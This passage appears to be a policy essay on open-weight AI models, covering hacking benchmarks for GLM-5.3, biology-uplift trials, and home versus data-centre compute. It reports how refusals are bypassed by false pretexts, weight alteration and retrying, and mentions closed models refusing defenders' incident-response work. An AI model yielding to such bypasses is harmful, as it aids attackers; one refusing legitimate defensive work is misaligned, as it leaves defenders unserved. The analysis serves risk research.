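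The first test, ExploitBench, uses known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The second test requires a model to take control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of the 100 tasks and Mythos Preview at 6%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on the second test.

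Differences this small could easily be luck, so the results don't show that Mythos Preview is better. Four successes in 100, compared with none for GLM-5.2, are also weak evidence that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. The larger test is more convincing. Z.ai's own figures also show a big jump on ExploitBench, under a different scoring method, from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

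An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. Kumari adds that the researchers, using the model, also found exploitable flaws in graphics and wireless drivers and in the software of networked devices.

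In another session, a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two publicly known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome, into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's time and eight hours of the model's, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. People who had installed the fixes were safe from this attack. For everyone else, the result suggests that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks could shrink to less than a day.

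#### The safeguards

The version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai released refuses most openly harmful requests. Anthropic tested three ways around these refusals in a simulated world, with 50 trials of each. The model complied in 64% of trials when researchers gave it a false explanation, 92% when they used a form of access that Anthropic does not offer for Claude, and 100% when they altered its weights. Claude, with its safeguards on, never complied in the tests that the researchers could run on it.

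News reports give different prices for altering the weights because Anthropic gave two figures (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). The company used about 2,200 hours of computing on data-centre chips, worth roughly $4,400, and estimated in a footnote that a practised team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Before the change, the model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in standard tests. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and answered science questions as well as before. An attacker can avoid even the lower price by downloading a copy that somebody else has altered.

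Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the officially released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks and that the model refused none of them. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Irregular also found that memorisation makes some of the scores less trustworthy. When it hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model had often memorised the original code, which helped in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the correct version can spot the change, but memory is much less help with a flaw that has always been in the program.

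#### The American government's figures

CAISI's September assessment seems less alarming. It put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models. Vonk reports that in CAISI's tests GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best American result, and 9.4% on the harder ExploitGym, compared with 44.4%.

The scores differ partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave marks for partial progress, while Anthropic counted every attempt and gave credit only for complete exploits. The two organisations also compared GLM-5.3 with different models, Anthropic with its own from April and CAISI with the best American model it had tested by September. A model that in August matches the best model from April is about four months behind, so the findings agree.

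CAISI's figures also show how fast open-weight models are improving. CAISI had scored Kimi K3, unveiled in July, at 32% on ExploitBench, already higher than GLM-5.2.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is considering going public. Anthropic's analysis ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. But CAISI, Irregular and Z.ai have different interests, and all three found that the model was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's commercial motive therefore casts less doubt on its measurements than on its judgement that the model's weak safeguards significantly help attackers.

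### What fits on a gaming PC

None of the open-weight models in these tests is known to fit on a gaming PC. GLM-5.3 is as large as GLM-5.2, so running it privately requires renting or buying data-centre hardware. Far fewer people can get that hardware than can download the file.

GLM-5.3-Flash is smaller, but its $20.40, eight-hour attack ran on Z.ai's servers, so it does not show that the model would work at home. To fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, the model would need no more than about 40 billion parameters, and fewer for a long task. The attack would also take longer on a home PC. Tom's Hardware estimates that $20.40 buys between 100 and 300 million tokens, and a gaming card that writes 112 tokens per second would need more than ten days to write 100 million. Most of the tokens are probably text that the model reads, which is faster than writing, so a home PC might take a few days, which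 a patient attacker could accept.

Small models may still catch up sooner in hacking than in other fields, because they can test an exploit and try again. If the number of parameters needed for a given level of hacking skill falls as quickly as it has for general tests, a model that hacks as well as GLM-5.3 could fit on one gaming graphics card by about the end of 2027.

### Attacks on record

Researchers at New York University built PromptLock, a prototype of ransomware that uses a local AI model to write parts of its code as it runs. (Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment for their return.) The model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a gaming PC. In August 2025, before the researchers explained that PromptLock was theirs, the security company ESET announced that it had found what it believed to be the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock had no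 victims, but it showed that a model running on a home computer could carry out at least part of an attack.

A real attack had used an open-weight model a month earlier. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had emailed malware called LameHug to Ukrainian officials. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the victim's computer. The hackers reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, which could have cut them off, rather than running it themselves. The commands were also simple enough for any competent hacker to write without AI.

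The most serious AI-assisted campaigns on public record used closed models. Saxe cites two campaigns that Anthropic described, one by criminals and one by spies, in which the attackers had Claude do much of the work. He expects privately run models to let criminals manage teams of hacking agents in the same way.

There is little direct evidence so far that open-weight models have made attacks worse, but this is less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic could describe those campaigns because the attackers' requests went through its servers. When an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on their own hardware, the victim sees the break-in but usually can't tell which model helped, or whether any did. Records of misuse will therefore tend to show closed models even if criminals have switched to open ones.

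### Defenders with the same tools

Hugging Face provides the best-known example of defence with an open-weight model. After an intrusion in July 2026, its staff used GLM-5.2 to work out what the intruders had done, because the American closed models they tried refused to help. Investigators have to show the model real attack commands and ask what they do, which a filter can easily misclassify as planning an attack. Running a model privately also lets investigators keep stolen passwords and customers' data on their own computers.

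The case shows that safeguards can fail defenders when they most need help, but not that everyone must be able to download the model. A closed developer could have met the same need by verifying Hugging Face's identity and lifting the filters for its staff, if it had arranged this before the emergency. Hugging Face also had the hardware and expertise to run a very large model, which few households or small hospitals have.

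Z.ai argues that such arrangements leave out too many people. The company said in a news report by Baptista and Chen that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few closed providers. This argument is especially strong for open-source maintainers, because a volunteer who looks after a widely used program can protect millions of people with one repair but may never be invited to join a scheme like Project Glasswing.

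Checking and repairing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai claims that its systems, working with Chinese security teams, found 2,436 in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. When it announced GLM-5.3, only 53 of these were public, and the company was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. Some may already have been fixed, but a volunteer who receives dozens of reports in a week still has to check each one, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else. AI can help with all of this, but maintainers' time may now limit defence more than the quality of their models does.

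### Who gains, and for how long

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask whether the balance favours attack or defence, since the right policy either way is to push it towards defence. That is fair advice for someone designing defences, but someone deciding whether to publish a model needs to know who would gain from it, which depends on how quickly the targets get security fixes.

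For browsers, phones and large online services, wide distribution could work roughly as Altman hoped. Many people look for flaws, a paid team fixes them, and most users get the fix automatically. Attackers may do well for some months after each jump in capability, while both sides are finding previously unknown flaws. Defenders should then gain as the easily found flaws run out, if they check new code before releasing it.

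The evidence suggests that attackers will have the advantage for years against old industrial controls, neglected hospital systems and cheap connected devices. Better models find more flaws in these systems, but few of the fixes get installed. The argument that wide distribution spreads misuse is strongest here. Even so, most successful attacks on such systems would fall far short of a catastrophe, because people can disconnect a machine, restore its data and learn from what happened. The exception would be an attack that disabled the same unpatched controller at many power stations at once.

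Of the four positions, preparing before capabilities spread fits the evidence on hacking best. Withholding a closed model gains a few months before open-weight models catch up, and home PCs will probably be able to run comparable models some time later. A software company can repair its main products in a few months, but equipment meant to last twenty years can't be replaced that quickly. The operator of an old pump controller can still take it off the public internet in an afternoon, without waiting for anyone to find a flaw in it.

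## Attack and defence in biology

When somebody finds a flaw in a phone's software, the manufacturer can send a repair to millions of phones overnight. Nobody can protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make enough doses, and health workers have to give them to people one at a time. Meanwhile, a contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further effort from the person who released it.

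Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, for the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. If an outbreak starts with one person, the *n*th round of infections contains about *R*ⁿ people, as long as nearly everyone is still susceptible. If each round takes five days, the numbers are as follows:

| *R* | New infections in the round at day 50 | New infections in the round at day 100 |
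|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59,000 | 3.5 billion |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1.5 | 58 | 3,300 |
| 0.9 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

Real outbreaks slow down well before they reach billions, because people stay at home and the virus runs out of people to infect. But even the Covid-19 vaccines, developed faster than any before them, took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to the first approval based on full trials. Most of the world's population waited longer for a dose. This delay is why Dario Amodei fears that biological attackers will outpace defenders.

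It also makes biology the hardest case for Altman's view that many good owners can contain a few bad ones. Even if ten million well-meaning people asked their home systems for a vaccine design on the first day of an epidemic, they would still have to wait for the same trials and factories. Equal tools don't give the two sides equal chances if an attacker can finish the work in one room and the defenders have to reach billions of people. The problem is less severe for pathogens that don't spread between people, since an attack would harm only those directly exposed.

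### What a model can and cannot supply

A capable model can explain a scientific paper, turn a vague aim into a plan, and suggest why an experiment failed. It will keep answering basic questions, however many the user asks. It cannot supply materials, equipment or hands-on skill.

These obstacles limit different attackers. Lack of knowledge stops an untrained person at the start and whenever something goes wrong. Materials and equipment are hard to get for anyone outside a laboratory, because some suppliers check their customers, and a private laboratory costs money and may attract attention. A professional biologist already has access and skill, so she would need a model only for the parts outside her speciality. AI advice is therefore most useful to someone who has nearly everything else, or to a small group whose members have it between them.

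Troubleshooting is also slower than in hacking, where a model can test its own work. In biology, the owner has to do the experiment, wait days, and then describe the result accurately enough for the model to interpret it. Pictures may help with the description. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), the download page for a model built for consumer hardware, includes a component that lets the model read images offline.

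### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to catch dangerous biology questions.

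The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. They were trained only in safety, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

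The AI group did somewhat better on the individual tasks, with a higher success rate at four of the five. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all.

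If ten attackers each have a 1% chance of success without AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI multiplied each attacker's chance by 1.4, the overall risk would be 13%, and at the two ends of the interval it would be 7% or 23%. This is only an illustration, because an attack has many steps and AI could affect a whole attempt differently from a single task.

The trial was also too small to rule out a large effect. The researchers planned it assuming that 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways, since the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. But a real attacker could also study at home and keep trying for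 longer than eight weeks, which would make it easier.

The trial's other limitation is that participants used the models available in the summer of 2025, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Frontier models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is out of date as a guide to what the best ones could do for a beginner.

The study is a better guide to home PCs, where models had caught up with GPT-5's medium setting on Artificial Analysis's index by April 2026. By late 2026, a PC owner can probably get about as much help offline as the study's participants had, except on questions that depend on an obscure detail.

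### Tests of open-weight models

In OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker retraining the company's gpt-oss models to see how dangerous they could become. They assumed the attacker had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, which is far more than most owners of a gaming PC could spend.

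They worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. First they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, which did not noticeably reduce its general ability. Then they trained it further on biology, including material experts had helped write, and taught it to use a web browser for research.

OpenAI's closed model o3 still did better than the retrained model on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats. The retrained model was generally more capable than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But on most tests, at least one of those three came close to the planned release version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities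 of open-weight models.

The three rival open-weight models were not retrained in the same way as gpt-oss, so the comparison underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. It therefore probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

The retrained model was weakest at correcting mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test based on procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online. A strong human expert scored 36.4%, and every model, including o3, scored lower.

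The study did not cover gpt-oss-20b, the version that runs on a gaming PC. According to OpenAI, this model needs as little as 16 GB of memory, while gpt-oss-120b needs a chip with 80 GB. The smaller model also answered fewer difficult science questions correctly, 71.5% compared with 80.1%. The results for gpt-oss-120b are therefore probably an upper limit on what gpt-oss-20b could do in biology.

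#### A home-runnable model in 2026

Newer small models do well on biology tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with the company's first open-weight model in November, compares 13 open-weight models, of which only Muse Glimmer is known to fit comfortably on a gaming card. The most relevant test covers practical laboratory work with human pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

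All 13 models scored between 48% and 61% on a written test about dangerous pathogens. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the human comparison, says that a score of 31% already beats the median expert on questions in their own field. A model that runs at home can therefore outscore a typical specialist on this test.

People using such models may still achieve very little. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, both far too large for a gaming PC. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

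Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help, but the trial cannot establish this because it had no group working without AI. The average score is also the wrong measure if one success among many attempts may be enough. The person who scored 56 matters more than the nine others, although someone with a partly correct plan is still far from making a virus.

The company decided that Beam's marginal risk was immaterial because similar models were already available. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta reasoned the same way about an open-weight coding model.

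#### Willingness to answer

A model's knowledge and its willingness to share it can differ widely. In July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. In Reflection AI's tests, GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate models on pathogens and came first on practical virology.

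Reflection AI also gave the 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should refuse. Muse Glimmer, the model most suitable for a home PC, refused 77% as its developer released it, more than any other model. Beam refused 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%, while none of the other ten refused more than 36%. However, an owner can remove Muse Glimmer's tendency to refuse.

### Is information the bottleneck?

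Sceptics say that a lack of information was never the obstacle to making biological weapons. Anyone can read much of the science in journals and textbooks. In the early 1990s the cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, yet its biological attacks caused no known deaths. On this view, a would-be attacker mainly lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing a job and watching others do it.

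Several results from the laboratory trial support the sceptics. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping much, while the group without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped.

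The opposing argument is that patient expert help is new, even if the information is not. Someone who misunderstands a step in a textbook has nobody to correct him unless he finds an expert. Most experts would refuse to help a stranger make a pathogen, and many would report him. A private model on his home PC would neither refuse nor report him once he had removed its refusals.

There is good evidence that AI helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were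 not getting all the help available. Nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners trying to develop biological weapons.

The details of the laboratory trial don't fully support either side. More than half of the beginners without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected them to find hard because people usually learn the skill beside a teacher. Assembling DNA was much harder than expected, and the models frequently gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for it. Part of the difficulty was a lack of correct information, which better models might provide.

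The sceptics are therefore right that good advice does not make someone a competent laboratory worker, at least within eight weeks. But the failures of mid-2025 models do not rule out that better advice could matter. The trial is also weak evidence about people with a biology degree and a year of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with some expertise can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, which beginners often cannot do. Such people may gain more from AI than the trial's participants did, and they already have some of the practical skill that the sceptics regard as the main barrier.

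### Defences that do not depend on the model

Governments can reduce the danger without controlling anyone's AI. Some defences make an attack harder to prepare, and others limit the damage it does. Both kinds work the same way whether the attacker used a home system, a closed model or a library.

#### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This blocks an attacker at a stage where advice alone won't help him. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that doesn't. The American government's 2024 screening framework applied to federally funded research, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Benchtop machines that make DNA, the weak point in Howard's example, need similar controls.

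AI makes screening both harder and better. Some models can design proteins that resemble nothing on an existing list, so screeners need tools that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. A model's refusals are a poor substitute for screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes tests in which a language model's tendency to refuse was a poor guide to how risky its protein sequences were. The review treats tests of models, ways to trace them and later checks as complementary because each can fail. For example, an owner may be able to remove an identifying mark from a model's weights by retraining the model.

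#### Detecting an outbreak early

Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and may find a new pathogen before doctors notice unusual illness. AI can help them sort through large amounts of genetic data. In an outbreak with an *R* of 3 and five days between rounds of infection, detecting the pathogen ten days sooner means responding when each round has a ninth as many new cases.

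Many countries began testing sewage during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of that testing looks for particular known viruses, which is cheaper than searching for anything unusual but might miss an engineered one.

#### Cleaning indoor air

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable airborne pathogens. Combined with masks, they can stop an outbreak that neither measure would stop alone. Suppose that *R* is 3, that cleaner air prevents 40% of infections, and that masks prevent half of the rest. *R* then falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. With cleaner air alone, *R* would be 1.8, and with masks alone it would be 1.5, so the outbreak would keep growing.

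Clean air and masks are the best reply to the worry that a single success among millions of owners would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They can let many infections through and still end an epidemic, as long as each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. DNA screening, by contrast, has to stop every attacker, because one missed order could start an epidemic. However, clean air and masks do nothing for the first victims, and they work only against pathogens that spread through the air.

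AI adds little to the work of cleaning indoor air, since that work is mainly installing and paying for equipment. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for how much clean air a building needs when infection is a risk. Building owners have to follow it only if a local code or a contract requires it.

#### Making vaccines sooner

AI may help scientists design vaccines, but design was already the quickest part of developing a Covid-19 vaccine. The American company Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, about two months after the virus's sequence became public. Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days by preparing vaccine designs, trial sites and factories in advance.

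American policy has partly gone the other way. In August 2025 the government began winding down almost $500 million of mRNA vaccine development projects. Scientists can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus especially quickly.

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late to contain an outbreak with an *R* of 3. If masks or cleaner air had already cut *R* to 1.5, there would be only a few thousand new infections per round of transmission when the first doses arrived. Governments can stockpile masks within months, but refitting schools, hospitals and offices to clean their air takes years, so governments would have to start that work before anyone has shown that a home system can help make a pathogen.

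## Whether larger computers keep defenders ahead

Someone with a gaming PC and a company with a data centre can download the same model, but the company can get far more work out of it. That might help large defenders make up for having to protect everybody at once. It also casts doubt on Altman's idea that individuals could keep one another in check, because organisations would have more powerful tools than individuals.

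### What more computing buys

Extra chips let their owner run more copies of a model at once, make more attempts at the same task, and give each copy longer to reason before it answers, but they don't make the model itself smarter. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to deploy tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks.

If a model finds a particular software flaw in 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts give it about a 63% chance of finding the flaw at least once. Repeated attempts can also get past refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

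Suppose each attempt takes a million tokens. A PC with an RTX 5070 would take about four hours per attempt at 70 tokens per second, the middle of the range that Strata's developers report for that card. The table compares that PC with a cluster of 1,000 machines, each no faster than the PC.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Time on one home PC | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
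| 1 | 1% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 | 10% | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| 100 | 63% | 17 days | 4 hours |
| 300 | 95% | 50 days | 4 hours |

The cluster can make all 300 attempts in an afternoon, but it cannot finish any single attempt sooner, because the model generates each token from the ones before it.

A real data centre would do better than this. Its chips are faster, and each has room for more conversations, which matters because a chip can write a token for every conversation in its memory each time it reads the model's weights. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for gaming cards, an RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model has room for two conversations of 8,000 tokens, while a data-centre chip with 80 GB has room for eight. Artificial Analysis now rates data-centre systems by how many AI agents they can serve at once per megawatt.

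Large computers have the greatest advantage on tasks that the model hardly ever manages. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a patient owner can wait a few weeks. If it succeeds once in a million, she would need about 450 years to reach a 63% chance of success, while the cluster would need five and a half months.

More attempts don't help if the model lacks a necessary skill and fails the same way every time. They also help only if there is a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A program can check a hundred possible exploits, but it can't do the same for laboratory procedures.

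### How much computing people have at home

Individual gaming cards compare quite well with data-centre chips. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the American think tank IAPS, estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as top gaming cards in 2025, rising to five times by 2035. The gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much. Most of a company's advantage in computing power over a home user comes from the number of chips it owns.

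Home computers also have a lot of computing power in total. In 2024 NVIDIA claimed that more than 100 million PCs and workstations had its RTX graphics cards. The RTX 3060 was the most common card among Steam users in July 2026, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*. By NVIDIA's specifications, it is about 5% as fast as an H100, so 100 million of them would equal about 5 million H100s.

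The true figure could easily be 3 million or 15 million. Many people own faster cards, and an RTX 5090 is about eight times as fast as an RTX 3060. NVIDIA's count is also two years old and leaves out other manufacturers. But it includes office machines, and some of the cards have since failed. AI Impacts, a research project that tried to estimate the world's total GPU capacity, found little data on how long cards last.

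Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought data-centre AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, with 12 to 16 million in operation. The total had tripled in a year. If it triples again in 2026, it will reach about 60 million, and home cards will have roughly 5% to 25% as much computing power as data centres. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone equalled 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

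Home cards compare better on memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can write for one user. A hundred million RTX 3060s would together have about half the 70 million terabytes per second that Epoch AI gave for all AI chips in March 2026. But a data centre gets more tokens from the same bandwidth by serving many users each time it reads the model's weights.

Electricity is a less useful comparison. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, has claimed that *Fortnite* players' computers and consoles amount to 30 gigawatts. Zuhair notes in *Fortnite Gamers' PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* that this figure counts the whole player base, not the machines in use at any one time. The AI chips that Epoch AI tracked would draw just over 10 gigawatts, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, but they do far more AI work per watt than gaming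 machines.

No single person controls all those gaming PCs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, roughly 4 million times as much as the owner of one RTX 5090. If about 660,000 Steam users own an RTX 5090, their cards together have less computing power than the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

But large computers are already used for other work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A company that uses its chips to look for flaws in other people's software may have to turn away paying customers.

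### Pooling home computers

Well-meaning owners could narrow the gap by combining their machines. This works best when the machines rarely have to communicate.

A thousand volunteers could each search a different part of a program for flaws and send in a short report. Folding@home is a good precedent. Its volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move, to help drug research. At its peak, the project performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at the time.

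Pooling of this kind probably favours defenders, because they can openly ask the public for help and someone planning an epidemic can't. But a criminal can still take over strangers' PCs or use exposed AI systems like those SentinelLABS found.

Owners could also pool their PCs to run a model too large for any one of them. About a dozen RTX 5090s could hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, but each token would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each handover took 50 milliseconds, a token would take 0.6 seconds and a 20,000-token answer would take more than three hours. A small group could tolerate that delay.

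#### Training over the internet

Training needs much more communication between chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips normally have to update one another several times a second. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company that builds training networks, describes internet connections as 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre.

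Home users can typically upload about 60 megabits per second. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, if the machines shared every update in full:

1. Each update uses 32 bits per parameter, and a machine has to send and receive it, which makes 2 × 671 billion × 32, or about 43 trillion bits.
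2. At 60 million bits per second, this takes about 8 days.
3. Training takes about 235,000 updates, or roughly 5,000 years.

A method called DiLoCo lets each machine train separately for up to 500 steps before it shares what it has learned. That would cut the 5,000 years to about ten, and sending the updates at lower precision would shorten it further. But the separate copies learn less efficiently. Sevilla estimates that training with 10,000 participants might take six times as much computation as training in one place.

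With DiLoCo, every participant also has to store the whole model, which rules out gaming PCs if the model is large. Pluralis avoids this by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. It has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers' computers.

Other projects have trained larger models, though their networks can include small data centres as well as home PCs. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on machines that alternated between working separately for about 38 minutes and sharing updates for 7 minutes. In December 2025 Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model on a network called Templar, which had about 1/300 of the training speed of a leading data centre. The largest models trained over the internet by then had used about a thousandth of the computation used for xAI's Grok 4.

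The computation used in projects that train models over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the projects would have to attract an enormous number of chips. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could train a model at today's frontier, but Bitcoin miners earn money for taking part.

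Even the Folding@home figure is twenty times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so the difficulty of inspecting home computers could matter a great deal.

Pooled machines may be more useful for improving an existing model. In one kind of post-training, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Making the attempts takes most of the computation and needs little communication between machines. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Volunteers, or criminals with enough hijacked computers, might therefore improve a published model considerably, much as Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

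Large companies can use the same techniques. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from companies that link their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible company project that would spread 10 gigawatts of training over a dozen sites. Better methods for training across distant chips could therefore increase the largest companies' lead.

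### Harms that large defenders can contain

Companies and states might make wide distribution tolerable by finding and blocking most of what malicious home users attempt. Suppose a browser company and a criminal use the same model to look for the same flaw, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding it. The company, with 1,000 machines, will almost certainly find the flaw in an afternoon, while the criminal, with one PC, has about a 6% chance of finding it in the first day. The company could probably also afford a better model.

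This advantage is most useful when attacks pass through systems that a large defender controls. An email provider can check every message for fraud, and a social network can look for groups of fake accounts. These defenders don't have to stop every attack, because blocking 99% of fraudulent messages keeps most people safe and greatly reduces what criminals earn.

So far there is no sign of a surge in everyday cyber harm. In polls by Epoch AI and the research company Ipsos, American adults were no more likely to report a cyber incident in September 2026 than in June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But the polls cover too short a period to show much about models that people run at home, and they cannot measure the risk of a rare catastrophe.

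### Harms that need only one success

An attacker may not need more computing power than anyone else. If he needs one explanation of 20,000 tokens, his home PC can write it in about five minutes. A company with a million times as much computing power could write it faster, but that wouldn't help the company stop him, and it may not know he exists.

This applies most clearly to an engineered disease. If every defender's computing power doubled overnight, testing a vaccine and installing air filters would still take nearly as long.

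Old industrial equipment has a similar problem. A defender with large computers might find every flaw in a pump controller within a day, but an attacker needs only one that the water company hasn't repaired. More computing would help the defender only if it also made those repairs easier.

Large computers therefore do most to contain frequent attacks on well-maintained systems. They do least to prevent a rare attack that cannot be undone, which is the main worry of people who oppose wide distribution.

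### Dependence on large defenders

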